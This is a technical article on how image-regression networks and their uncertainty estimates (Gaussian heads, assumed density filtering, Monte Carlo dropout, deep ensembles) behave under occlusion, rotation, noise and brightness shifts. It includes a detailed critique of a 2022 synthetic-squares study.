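# Image-based regression networks under occlusion, rotation and noise, and how their uncertainty estimates respond

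## Image regression, input perturbations and uncertainty estimates

Image regression estimates one or more continuous numbers from an image, such as the position of an object in the frame, the angle of a chair, the count of cells in a microscope image or the volume of a heart chamber in an ultrasound scan. An image regressor's error has a size, in pixels, degrees or millilitres, whereas a classifier chooses among fixed categories and is either right or wrong. Most image regressors today are convolutional neural networks, which learn from images paired with the correct numbers, called labels.

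The images a network receives in use seldom match its training images exactly. Another object may block the object of interest, the camera may be tilted, or the sensor may be noisy in poor light. Errors tend to grow under such changes, so many networks output an uncertainty estimate with each predicted value to help a doctor or an engineer treat doubtful values with care. How well this works depends on the type of change and on which of several quite different methods the network uses to compute its uncertainty.

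### From pixels to numbers

To a computer, a greyscale picture is a grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, a feature map. One filter may give large values at vertical edges, another at corners. A simple non-linear function follows, usually the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Pooling then replaces each small block of the map by its average or its maximum, so the map shrinks. Later layers repeat these steps on the maps of earlier ones and respond to larger patterns. At the end, an output layer takes the remaining feature values h₁, h₂, … and forms a weighted sum:

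ŷ = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ

Training adjusts the filters, the weights wᵢ and the constant b to reduce a loss, most simply the squared difference between the output ŷ and the label y. A network that ignored the image would minimize squared error by always returning the mean of the training labels. This optimal constant solution is a useful baseline, since an image regressor that does no better has learned nothing from the image.

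A network that ends in this way regresses its coordinates directly. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) describes direct regression as the most common approach to the task. There are two popular alternatives. One is a heatmap network, which keeps the grid through to its output. For each point of interest, such as a person's left elbow, it outputs a map with one score per image location. A fixed rule then turns the map into coordinates by taking either the highest-scoring location or the score-weighted average position. The map holds more information than a pair of coordinates. For instance, two separate peaks mean that the picture fits two positions.

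The other detour goes through correspondences and is common for estimating a 6D pose, meaning the position and orientation of an object or camera, with three numbers for each. Wursthorn, Hillemann and Ulrich (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Ensembles for 6D Object Pose Estimation*, describe the usual pipeline. A detector finds the object, and a network matches pixels to points on a 3D model of it. A geometric solver, a variant of the Perspective-n-Point algorithm, then finds the pose from which those 3D points would project onto those pixels. The solver often works with RANSAC, which tries small random subsets of the matches and keeps the pose that fits the most matches.

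The choice of design matters when part of the object is hidden. In a direct regressor, the output layer adds up all the features, so corrupted features from the hidden region can distort the prediction even if the rest of the object is visible. A solver can in principle discard the bad matches and use the good ones. However, engineers cannot train a pipeline with a solver end to end, as deep ensembles, one of the main uncertainty methods, assume. Wursthorn and colleagues (2024) worked around this by training ten matching networks, computing a pose from each and measuring how much the ten poses differed.

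### Perturbations and distribution shift

A perturbation is a change to the input image. Occlusion covers part of the object, and an object cut off by the edge of the frame poses a similar problem. Rotation turns the whole image or the object within it. Noise adds a random amount to each pixel, in most experiments drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed standard deviation. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail.

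Noise and occlusion remove some of the evidence for the correct answer without changing it, whereas rotation can change the answer even when it removes no evidence. Rotating a square about its own centre leaves that centre in place, but rotating the whole image about the middle of the frame moves the square, and rolling a camera changes the camera's pose. A network should ideally be equivariant, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way. Convolution is equivariant to horizontal and vertical shifts, apart from the effects of image borders and pooling, because it applies the same filter at every position. Ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotation, since a filter tuned to vertical edges responds only weakly when those edges become horizontal.

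A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. A change in the distribution of the inputs is called covariate shift, and a change in the distribution of the labels is called prior probability shift. Wursthorn, Hillemann and Ulrich (2022), in *Comparison of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for CNN-Based Regression*, illustrate both with images of a grey square whose centre the network must locate. Changing the grey values without moving the square shifts the inputs, while placing squares near the border after training on squares around the middle shifts the labels. With images, the two kinds of shift are never fully separate, because a square in an unusual place also makes the image unusual. Wursthorn et al. treat rotated and occluded squares as a separate case, because the shape can be new while the position and brightness are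 ordinary.

Whether a perturbation amounts to a distribution shift depends on the training set. If a network was trained on noisy images, a new image with the same kind of noise is not a shift, even though the noise makes prediction harder.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hard and strange pictures correspond roughly to the two kinds of uncertainty in machine learning. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, which should be high on inputs unlike the training data and shrink as training data accumulate. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may give even odds in both cases,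 but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word. They also divide epistemic uncertainty by its causes. The chosen family of models may contain no good answer, or it may contain one that training on limited data failed to find.

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, popularized the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in computer vision and measured how each behaves. They trained a network on the Make3D dataset to estimate the depth of every pixel, then tested it on held-out Make3D images and on indoor scenes from another dataset, NYUv2. The average epistemic variance rose from 2.78 on Make3D to 4.87 on NYUv2, while the aleatoric variance changed little, from 0.485 to 0.461. When they used only a quarter of the training data, the epistemic variance rose to 7.73 on Make3D and 15.0 on NYUv2,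 while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.4 to 0.5. They concluded that epistemic uncertainty increases for examples unlike the training data and that aleatoric uncertainty does not.

That finding concerns particular estimators on particular datasets, but it has often been treated as a general law. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) calls its implications misleading and argues that the two terms are used for too many quantities. "Aleatoric", for example, has meant the randomness of the process that generated the training data, the randomness of the test data, and the average variance or entropy that a model predicts once its parameters are fixed. These can be equal but generally are not. The paper defines the reducible part of a model's uncertainty as the amount by which that uncertainty would fall after training on unlimited further data. Disagreement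 among models trained on the available data is only an estimate of that amount, and it can be a poor one.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also a modelling choice. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data that overlap when each example has one measured feature, so the uncertainty in the overlap looks irreducible. Adding a second feature separates the classes. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, where the uncertainty becomes epistemic for an analyst who has the coin's full physical state. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the distinction as a decision about where to stop refining. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reviews recent work suggesting that the two may not separate cleanly in practice in large networks.

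Occlusion shows why aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate. Suppose a robot must grasp a cup whose handle is hidden behind it. If the training set contained many such cups, the remaining uncertainty about the cup's orientation is aleatoric, because more images of the same kind would not remove it. If the robot can move its camera, however, that uncertainty becomes reducible. If the training set contained no cups with hidden handles, there is also epistemic uncertainty. It is therefore safer to interpret an estimator by what it computes than by whether it is labelled aleatoric or epistemic.

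### The Gaussian head

A Gaussian head is an output layer with two outputs per coordinate, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), where x is the image. Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one example, leaving out a constant, is

½ ln(σ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The network learns to estimate uncertainty without uncertainty labels. For an error e, the first term of the loss penalises a large σ² and the second penalises a small one. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = e². Over many similar images, the variance output therefore moves towards their average squared error. The network usually outputs ln(σ²), which keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero.

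The predicted variance also affects how the network learns the mean. The gradient of the loss with respect to μ is proportional to (μ − y)/σ², so examples with a large predicted variance influence the mean less. Kendall and Gal regard this as an advantage because it reduces the effect of wrong labels.

The cost is close to nothing. Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, timed a network for optical flow, the motion of each pixel between two video frames. The plain version processed 106 frames per second and a version with a probabilistic output layer 101. (Their layer used a Laplace distribution in place of the Gaussian, which hardly affects the cost.)

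A Gaussian head can predict higher variance for visible features that were associated with larger errors in training. In Kendall and Gal's depth images, the predicted variance was higher for distant surfaces, reflective surfaces and occlusion boundaries. It may not be higher for unfamiliar images, because the variance is another regression output computed from the same features as the mean, and no training example has fixed its value for such images. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) therefore classifies a Gaussian network trained by maximum likelihood as capturing aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty.

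### Assumed density filtering

Assumed density filtering (ADF) assigns a variance to each input pixel and passes a mean and a variance through every layer to turn a specified level of input noise into an output variance. Gast and Roth adapted it to convolutional networks in 2018.

The arithmetic for one filter is short. Let the filter have weights k₁, k₂, … and let each pixel carry independent noise of variance s². Multiplying a pixel by kᵢ multiplies its variance by kᵢ², and the variances of independent terms add. The variance of the filter's output is therefore

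s² Σ kᵢ²

A 3×3 filter that averages nine pixels has nine weights of 1/9, so Σ kᵢ² = 1/9 and the standard deviation of the noise falls to a third. A 3×3 edge filter with a column of −1s, a column of 0s and a column of 1s has Σ kᵢ² = 6, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of about 2.4. The formula does not include pixel brightness, so the output variance of a linear layer is the same for every picture.

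The content of the picture enters at the non-linear layers. For an incoming Gaussian with mean μ and variance v = σ², the mean and variance after a ReLU are

m = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

(μ² + v) Φ(μ/σ) + μσ φ(μ/σ) − m²

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. (Gast and Roth's paper prints μ + v in the variance formula where μ² + v is meant.) A unit whose mean lies two standard deviations above zero passes on about 96% of its variance. At two standard deviations below zero, it passes on less than 1%. The picture thus decides which units are open to the noise, and through them how much of it reaches the output.

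The input variance s² is set in advance. Gast and Roth fixed the input standard deviation at 0.01 and found that the exact value was not very important as long as it was small relative to the inputs. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza, 2019) takes the variance from the sensor's hardware specification or from a separate calibration. Neither procedure measures the noise in the image at hand. If the real noise grows tenfold and the setting stays the same, the ADF variance can change only indirectly, because the noisier image activates different units.

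The method is also approximate. It assumes that the units of each layer are independent, but neighbouring outputs of a 3×3 filter share six of their nine pixels. When a later layer adds two positively correlated values with weights of the same sign, the true variance exceeds the computed one. The method also assumes that every distribution is Gaussian, which stops being true at the first ReLU. *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions* (2021) points out that the approximation is not guaranteed to be good after several layers.

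ADF needs no extra weights, but it doubles the number of values in each layer and complicates the operations on them. It slowed Gast and Roth's network from 106 to 38 frames per second. After training on a different synthetic dataset, the network had an average log-likelihood (higher is better) of −3.9 on film scenes from the Sintel benchmark, compared with −6.9 for the probabilistic output layer and −7.1 for dropout. However, Gast and Roth included the propagated variances in the training loss, so the weights could adapt until the output variance suited the errors. Loquercio and colleagues apply ADF to networks that are already trained, so the weights do not adapt in this way.

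### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it switched on after training. The same image goes through the network T times, each time with different units missing, and yields outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. Their mean ȳ is the prediction. The variance, as Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, derive it, is

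1/τ + (1/T) Σ (ŷₜ − ȳ)²

The term 1/τ represents label noise. It follows from the training settings and is the same for every image, so only the spread of the outputs can respond to a perturbation. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout amounts to approximate inference in a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process, so they interpret the spread as uncertainty about the weights.

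Loquercio and colleagues offer a more mechanical reason why the spread should be larger for unusual inputs. A network with many more weights than it needs develops redundant features for patterns that appeared often in training, so losing a few units changes its output little. It lacks this redundancy for rare patterns, so losing units changes its output more.

The size of the spread is another matter, because it depends on the dropout rate. Take dropout just before the output layer, with a share q of the units dropped and the survivors scaled up to compensate. The variance of the output is then

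(q / (1 − q)) Σ wᵢ²hᵢ²

For a fixed network and image, raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 makes this variance nine times larger and the standard deviation three times larger. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) raises the related objection to the Bayesian reading that a real posterior distribution has to depend on the training data, while a dropout rate chosen beforehand does not. Loquercio and colleagues partly address this objection by choosing the rate after training, selecting from 20 candidates the one that gives the highest likelihood on labelled data.

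Estimating uncertainty with dropout is slow because it takes many passes through the network. Gast and Roth's flow network ran at 3 frames per second with 30 passes. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel, taking no longer than a single pass. However, Kendall and Gal, using a large network and 50 passes, didn't have enough GPU memory for this and reported a slowdown of about 50 times.

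Dropout on its own has no term for noise that varies from image to image, so researchers often combine it with another estimator. Kendall and Gal add a Gaussian head and replace the constant 1/τ with the average of the predicted variances. Loquercio and colleagues replace 1/τ with the ADF variance.

### The deep ensemble

A deep ensemble is a set of M networks with the same architecture and the same training data, but with different random starting weights and a different random order of the examples. In the recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues each network has a Gaussian head, and the ensemble returns

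μ̄ = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ̄² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The first sum in σ̄² is the average variance that the members predict, and the second is their disagreement. The recommended M is 5. Giving each member its own random resample of the data, an older way of making ensembles differ, made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the random starting points produced enough variety without it. On a small one-dimensional problem, the common shortcut of training several plain networks on squared error and using only their disagreement gave poorer uncertainty than learned variances did.

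Networks that fit the same training examples equally well can still disagree on images far from those examples, because the training data do not determine the function there. But agreement does not prove accuracy. Suppose five networks predict an object's position as 99, 100, 100, 100 and 101 px, each with σₘ = 1 px. Their disagreement contributes a variance of 0.4 px², so the ensemble's standard deviation is √1.4, or about 1.2 px. This estimate is the same whether the object is really at 100 px or is at 104 px and an occluding object has shifted all five predictions.

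An ensemble of M networks needs M times the training, memory and computation of a single network, although the members can run in parallel. Gustafsson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that ensembling had proved hard to beat in practice. They also tested conformal prediction and quantile regression, which produce prediction intervals, and scores based on feature density, which flag inputs whose predictions may be unreliable.

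### Measuring the error and the uncertainty

The usual measure of error is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error over the test images. It has the same units as the label and does not depend on the uncertainty estimate.

The negative log-likelihood used to train the Gaussian head can also evaluate any method that returns a mean and a variance. Lower scores are better. For an error of 4 px, the score is 0 + 16/2 = 8 when σ = 1 px. It falls to ½ ln 16 + 16/32, or about 1.89, when σ = 4 px, which is the lowest value possible for that error, and rises to about 2.80 when σ = 16 px. Overstating the uncertainty fourfold therefore raises the score by 0.9 points, while understating it fourfold raises it by 6.1, so a few confident mistakes can dominate an average. The negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast scores better on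 average than the true distribution. Its drawback is that a more accurate network can score better than a less accurate one even if its uncertainty fits its errors worse.

Coverage is the share of test images whose true value falls inside the predicted interval. For a Gaussian prediction, the 90% interval runs from μ − 1.645σ to μ + 1.645σ. With an error of 4 px, the true value lies outside the interval if σ = 1 px (±1.6 px) and inside it if σ = 4 px (±6.6 px). Uncertainty estimates are calibrated if they match the size of the actual errors, so that 90% intervals have 90% coverage, and overconfident if they are too small. A reliability diagram compares stated and measured coverage at many levels.

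Coverage is an average over images, so it can be high overall but low for some kinds of image. For example, intervals of one fixed width may cover 90% of the true values overall by covering nearly all of those for clear images and half of those for occluded ones. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish this marginal coverage from conditional coverage, a much stronger requirement that has to hold for almost every input separately.

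### Three separate questions

Testing an image regressor under perturbation involves three separate questions: whether the error rises, whether the uncertainty rises with it, and whether the uncertainty rises enough. Moderate noise may barely affect a network's error, in which case its uncertainty should stay flat. Uncertainty can also rise steadily with the degree of occlusion and still be far too small at every level.

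An uncertainty estimator can rank errors correctly without getting their size right, and the reverse is also possible. If four images have errors of 1, 2, 4 and 8 px, an estimator that returns standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 px ranks them perfectly but is overconfident by a factor of ten. An estimator that returns 4.6 px every time, the RMSE of the four, gets the size right on average but does not identify the image with the largest error. Kendall and Gal tested the two properties separately. For ranking, they discarded the most uncertain pixels step by step and checked that accuracy on the rest improved. For size, they compared how often errors fell within given bounds with how often the predicted distribution implied they should. In the ranking test, separate models of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty ranked the pixels in nearly the same way, which is awkward for the theory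 that divides uncertainty into these two parts.

The use determines which property matters. Selective prediction, in which a model withholds its answer when an uncertainty score exceeds a threshold, requires little more than a good ranking. A robot that weighs a camera's estimate against those of its other sensors also needs the size of the uncertainty to be right. Multiplying by a constant corrects a uniform error of scale, and a factor of ten would make the four small standard deviations above exact. An engineer has to estimate that factor on some set of pictures, normally clean ones, and it remains correct for perturbed pictures only if error and uncertainty grow in the same proportion.

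## A controlled test on images of squares

In their 2022 study, Wursthorn and two colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology compared uncertainty methods on generated images of a single grey square on a darker background. The network has to find the column and row of the square's centre. Because the researchers placed each square themselves, they knew the true centre exactly and could change one property of the image at a time. In photographs, lighting, background and viewpoint often change together, so it is hard to tell which of them caused an error or a misleading uncertainty estimate. The researchers were interested in robots that use a camera to locate and grasp objects, but they wanted to compare the methods on a small problem first.

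### The images and the networks

Each image measures 200 × 200 px and shows one square of constant size and brightness, with a little Gaussian noise (standard deviation 2 grey levels). The basic dataset has 700 training, 300 validation and 300 test images. The centres of the squares follow a Gaussian distribution around the middle of the frame. Wursthorn and colleagues give its standard deviation as 18 px², but px² is a unit of variance. If they meant a standard deviation of 18 px, about 95% of the centres lie within 35 px of the middle in each direction. If they meant a variance of 18 px², about 95% lie within 8 px. The border is 100 px from the middle, so in either case the training images contain few or no squares there.

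The network has three convolutional layers with 16, 32 and 64 filters of sizes 9 × 9, 5 × 5 and 3 × 3, or about 32,500 filter weights in all. Each layer also has a ReLU, average pooling and batch normalization, which rescales the features to a standard range. Pooling shrinks the map by factors of 2, 4 and 5, so 200 px become about five cells. A fully connected output layer, with a separate weight for every feature in every cell, then computes the two coordinates.

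Wursthorn and colleagues compared six variants of this network. Four use one method each: a Gaussian head, assumed density filtering (ADF), Monte Carlo dropout, or a deep ensemble of five networks trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. The other two combine dropout with a Gaussian head, as Kendall and Gal did, or with ADF, as Loquercio and colleagues did. The variant with dropout and ADF reuses the trained weights of the plain dropout network. They do not report the dropout rate or the number of forward passes, although both affect the estimated uncertainty.

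For changes in position, brightness, rotation and occlusion, Wursthorn and colleagues measured uncertainty as the spread of the outputs, either over dropout passes or over the five networks of the ensemble. This measure leaves out the variances predicted by the Gaussian heads, which the usual ensemble formula includes. For noise, they tested only ADF and the single network with a Gaussian head.

They compared the spread with what they call the absolute standard deviation, which measures how far the predictions lie from the true centre. The printed formula for the absolute deviation is

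(1/N) Σ (y − ŷ)²

This is the mean squared error because the square root is missing. The plots are in pixels, so the mistake may be only in the text. If the code also lacks the root, the plots understate errors below 1 px and overstate those above 1 px. An error of 0.1 px would appear as 0.01 and an error of 10 px as 100, which would affect every comparison between spread and error.

### Accuracy on clean images

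All six variants located the squares in the basic test set with an average error of less than half a pixel. A network that always returned the middle of the frame would have an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the positions, which is 18 px or about 4 px depending on the reading. The first two columns of numbers are from the study. The last column is ln(RMSE) + ½, the negative log-likelihood a variant would have if it reported its own RMSE as the standard deviation for every image.

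| Variant | RMSE (px) | Negative log-likelihood | Score with σ = RMSE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deep ensemble | 0.004 | −2.18 | −5.02 |
| Gaussian head | 0.028 | −1.55 | −3.08 |
| ADF | 0.046 | −0.85 | −2.58 |
| Dropout with ADF | 0.260 | 0.15 | −0.85 |
| Dropout | 0.266 | 0.79 | −0.82 |
| Dropout with Gaussian head | 0.495 | 0.14 | −0.20 |

The largest RMSE is more than a hundred times the smallest, although Wursthorn and colleagues describe the models' accuracy as roughly similar. They correctly report that dropout has a higher, and therefore worse, negative log-likelihood than ADF and the Gaussian head, but they say the same of the ensemble, which has the lowest score in the table.

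The ensemble's low score is mostly a result of its accuracy. A constant standard deviation of 0.004 px would have scored −5.02, which is better than the reported −2.18. A constant of either 0.11 px (28 times the ensemble's RMSE) or 0.0013 px (a third of the RMSE) would produce the reported score, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the ensemble was much too cautious on clean images or somewhat overconfident. Dropout with a Gaussian head was the least accurate variant, but its score is only 0.34 above the value in the last column, the smallest gap of the six.

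It is also unclear why the ensemble was so accurate. Averaging the predictions of five networks with independent errors of the same size divides the RMSE by √5. That would reduce the 0.028 px error of the single network with a Gaussian head to about 0.013 px, which is still three times the ensemble's error, so the ensemble's members were probably more accurate than the single network. Some of the differences between the variants may therefore come from how well each one happened to train rather than from its uncertainty method.

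### Squares in unfamiliar places

To test unfamiliar positions, Wursthorn and colleagues generated 40,000 images, one with the square centred on each pixel of the frame. The frame cuts off squares near its border, leaving about half of a square visible when its centre is on an edge and about a quarter when it is in a corner.

The maps of the spread for dropout, dropout with a Gaussian head, and the ensemble all have the same pattern. (Dropout with ADF gave essentially the same result as plain dropout.) The spread is low in the middle, where the training squares were, and rises as the square moves out of that region. It then falls again near the borders and in the corners, where the networks return positions near the training mean, the optimal constant solution, with little spread. An answer in the middle of the frame is wrong by at least 100 px for a square centred on an edge and by about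 141 px for one in a corner. The ensemble had the largest spread of the three and dropout with a Gaussian head the smallest.

Wursthorn and colleagues attribute the confident predictions to the cut-off squares, which were absent from the training data. The grid results cannot confirm this, because squares at the border are both incomplete and far from the training positions. One could separate the two causes by enlarging the canvas and placing complete squares at the same distance from the middle.

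Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018), in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, had already shown that networks can fail at unfamiliar positions even when nothing is cut off. Their networks had to return the coordinates of a single white pixel in a 64 × 64 px image. A network with 85,000 parameters had an average error of less than half a pixel when they trained it on a random 80% of the 3,136 possible positions and tested it on the other 20%. The same architecture failed completely when they trained it on three quarters of the frame and tested it on the remaining quarter. They tuned a smaller network to an average error of about 5 px on the unseen quarter, but it did poorly on the random split.

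Their solution, CoordConv, adds two input channels that contain the column and row of each pixel. With them, a network of only 900 parameters worked well on both splits. Liu and colleagues suspected that max-pooling, batch normalization and fully connected layers contributed to the original failure, but did not measure each one's effect. The network in the squares study has the last two. Liu and colleagues did not estimate uncertainty, so their experiment shows only that changing the architecture can prevent errors that an uncertainty estimate would otherwise have to flag.

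Wursthorn and colleagues also tested interpolation, with a second training set in which the squares formed a cluster in the middle of the frame and a ring around it, leaving a gap with training positions on both sides. The ensemble's spread was low at the training positions and higher elsewhere, including the gap. Plain dropout also had a larger spread in the gap, but dropout with a Gaussian head had a smaller one. The researchers suggest that the loss function caused this difference, since they trained plain dropout on squared error and the other variant on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. If so, the loss can affect whether dropout's spread increases in a gap in the training data, even though dropout computes the spread the same way in both cases.

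### Brighter and darker images

For the brightness test, Wursthorn and colleagues added the same grey value to every pixel of an image. Dropout's spread increased with the size of the shift, as it should, but did not match the actual error. They attributed this mismatch to dropout's estimates not being calibrated. Dropout with a Gaussian head behaved similarly, but its spread was generally larger. The ensemble's spread matched the error better. It stayed low until the shift reached about 100 grey levels, then rose more slowly than the error, so the ensemble was overconfident for the largest shifts.

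It is not very surprising that the ensemble tolerated shifts of up to 100 grey levels, because adding a constant to the whole image doesn't change the contrast between the square and its background. An edge filter with a column of −1s and a column of 1s gives the same output before and after the shift, because its weights add up to zero. Apart from effects at the image border, only filters whose weights don't add up to zero give a different output.

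The test is also lenient because all the squares were in the middle of the frame, close to the mean training position. A network that ignored the unfamiliar image and returned the training mean would therefore have been almost exactly right. It would have made large errors on bright squares away from the middle, but the test did not include any. Each point on the curves is also an average of only ten predictions.

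The ensemble compared less well with the dropout networks when the training set of 7,000 images covered both dark and light ones. The dark images had grey values of around 50 to 100, and the light ones 200 to 250. Both dropout variants handled the brightness levels in between, where their error changed smoothly. The ensemble's error was higher outside the two trained ranges. The spread of its predictions also rose there and matched the error better than the dropout estimates did, but it was still too small. The ensemble had very low error on clean images, but Wursthorn and colleagues conclude that it generalized less well than the dropout networks in this test.

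### Rotated squares

The rotation test contains 360 images, one for each whole number of degrees. Since the centre stays in place, a perfect regressor would return the same position at every angle. Wursthorn and colleagues plot the results for the ensemble, whose uncertainty estimates agreed best with the error. Its error and spread both peak at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° and are lowest at multiples of 90°.

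A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so apart from the noise, the 360 images contain only 90 different views. At 45° the square is a diamond, 41% wider than before and with no horizontal or vertical edges, the only kinds in the training images. Rotation does not change the square's brightness-weighted centre, so a network that computed this centre would have been unaffected. The peaks therefore suggest that the networks had learned a rule that depends on horizontal or vertical edges.

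The rotation test is the clearest success in the study. Unfamiliarity is easy to define as the angle from the nearest upright position, and the ensemble's spread rises and falls with its error over the whole range of angles. However, the square stays complete throughout, and the result is limited to an object with fourfold symmetry.

### Occluded squares

To test occlusion, Wursthorn and colleagues covered the square by increasing amounts along one axis. They plot the results for dropout with a Gaussian head, whose uncertainty agreed best with the error in this test. The predicted spread increases with the degree of occlusion, but only for the column coordinate, the direction in which they covered the square. This is more useful than a single warning for the whole image because a robot, for example, could still rely on the row coordinate while looking for a better view to determine the column.

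In principle, a network could find the centre of most of these squares exactly. All the squares are the same size, so one visible vertical edge is enough to calculate the horizontal centre. But a network trained on complete squares can fit its training data without learning this rule. It might instead return the middle of the visible part, which is 10 px to the left of the true centre if an object covers the rightmost 20 px of the square. Training on occluded squares could remove this error, so the uncertainty in this test is largely epistemic.

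The spread rose when an object hid part of the square but fell when the image border cut part of it off, even though part of the square is missing from the image in both cases. The choice of method does not explain the difference, because dropout with a Gaussian head produced both results after training on the same basic dataset. A missing part alone does not seem to make the spread fall, so the square's unfamiliar position at the border probably matters as well. However, Wursthorn and colleagues do not report how much of the square they covered, and the occlusions may have been milder than the cuts at the border.

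The contrast matters in practice because objects often leave a camera's view gradually. If a network for real objects behaved the same way, its uncertainty might rise when something blocked the object of interest and fall when that object moved out of the frame, even if both made the prediction much worse.

### Noisy images

In the noise test, Wursthorn and colleagues increased the Gaussian noise in the images without retraining the networks. Both methods' uncertainty estimates stayed relatively low as long as the square was recognizable. At higher noise levels, the Gaussian head's estimate rose steeply (exponentially, in their description), while ADF's increased only slightly.

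The exponential rise in σ probably comes from the ReLU and the log scale of the output. Noise averages to zero before a ReLU but not after it, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. If a filter's output is pure noise with standard deviation s, its average after the ReLU is about 0.4s. Average pooling preserves this shift, so the features that reach the output layer change roughly in proportion to the noise. The Gaussian head outputs a weighted sum of these features as ln(σ²), so σ changes roughly exponentially with the noise. For example, if every additional 10 grey levels of noise add 1.4 to ln(σ²), σ doubles each time.

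This reasoning explains the shape of the curve but not why σ rose. All the training images had the same amount of noise, so the network could not learn that noisier images lead to larger errors. With different weights, the same features could have made σ shrink, so the rise was fortunate. One trained network is not enough to show that Gaussian heads usually respond this way.

The ADF result depends on the input noise variance, which Wursthorn and colleagues do not report. As long as the noise is small enough to leave the same ReLU units active, a tenfold increase in the stated input standard deviation produces a tenfold increase in the output standard deviation. If Wursthorn and colleagues had raised this setting along with the noise in the images, the estimate should have risen substantially. The nearly flat curve suggests that they left the setting fixed, as Gast and Roth, whose code they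 used, had done. In that case, the test does not show how ADF performs when given the correct noise level, as Loquercio and colleagues intended.

The steeper curve also does not show that the Gaussian head was better, because an estimate that rises exponentially can start below the error and end far above it. In their discussion of this test, Wursthorn and colleagues do not compare either estimate with the error.

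The squares experiment did not test dropout or the ensemble on noisy images, but *Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction* (2024) compares the two on a medical regression task. Adding noise changed the distribution of the ensemble's uncertainty values by about 10%, measured by relative entropy, and the change for dropout was about ten times smaller. This suggests that an ensemble can respond to noise that hardly affects dropout, although the measure does not show whether either response matched the growth in error.

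No direct replication of the squares study seems to have appeared. The closest later experiment is in *DeepUQ* (Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord, 2024), which also used small synthetic images, but with a task whose correct uncertainty was known. The networks predicted the sum of all pixel values in 32 × 32 px images of galaxies. If each of the 1,024 pixels has independent noise with standard deviation s, the standard deviation of the sum is √1024 × s, or 32s. *DeepUQ* set the pixel noise so that the correct output uncertainty was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, for sums between 0 and 2.

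The researchers tested ensembles of ten networks, each predicting the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and deep evidential regression, in which a single network outputs the four parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. When training the ensembles, they multiplied each example's loss by its predicted standard deviation to keep high predicted variances from weakening the training of the mean. They also ran experiments with noise in the labels instead of the inputs, and repeated everything on a straight-line problem without images, for a total of 12 experiments per method.

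The predicted uncertainty increased with the true uncertainty in all the experiments, but its size was often wrong. Nevin and colleagues counted an estimate as consistent if the true value lay within one standard deviation of the predicted uncertainties. Ensembles met this criterion in seven of their 12 experiments, and evidential regression met it in two of 12. Both methods did worst on images with the highest level of pixel noise. Widely scattered predictions meet the criterion more easily than tightly clustered ones with a small bias.

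The two studies also used different training noise. Nevin and colleagues trained a separate model for each noise level and tested it at that level, whereas Wursthorn and colleagues trained at one level and tested at higher ones, which is a distribution shift. The galaxy experiments show that a Gaussian head can misestimate the effect of pixel noise even after training on it, so there is less reason to trust its estimate at noise levels absent from training.

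### The paper's conclusions

Wursthorn and colleagues conclude that the methods handle interpolation well but not extrapolation. They also conclude that uncertainty rises, as desired, for rotated and occluded squares, and that deep ensembles give the best estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

The evidence on extrapolation is the strongest, because uncertainty fell at the border for all three methods. The conclusion about interpolation is too favorable, because the ensemble made larger errors and was overconfident in the gap between dark and light images, and the spread of dropout with a Gaussian head did not reveal the gap between the cluster and the ring.

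The conclusion about rotation and occlusion rests on selected results. Wursthorn and colleagues tested three methods on each perturbation but plotted only the one whose uncertainty agreed best with the error, which differed each time. An engineer has to choose a method before knowing which will do best, and so should expect worse agreement than these plots show. The plots also do not show whether the ensemble's spread kept pace with its error under occlusion.

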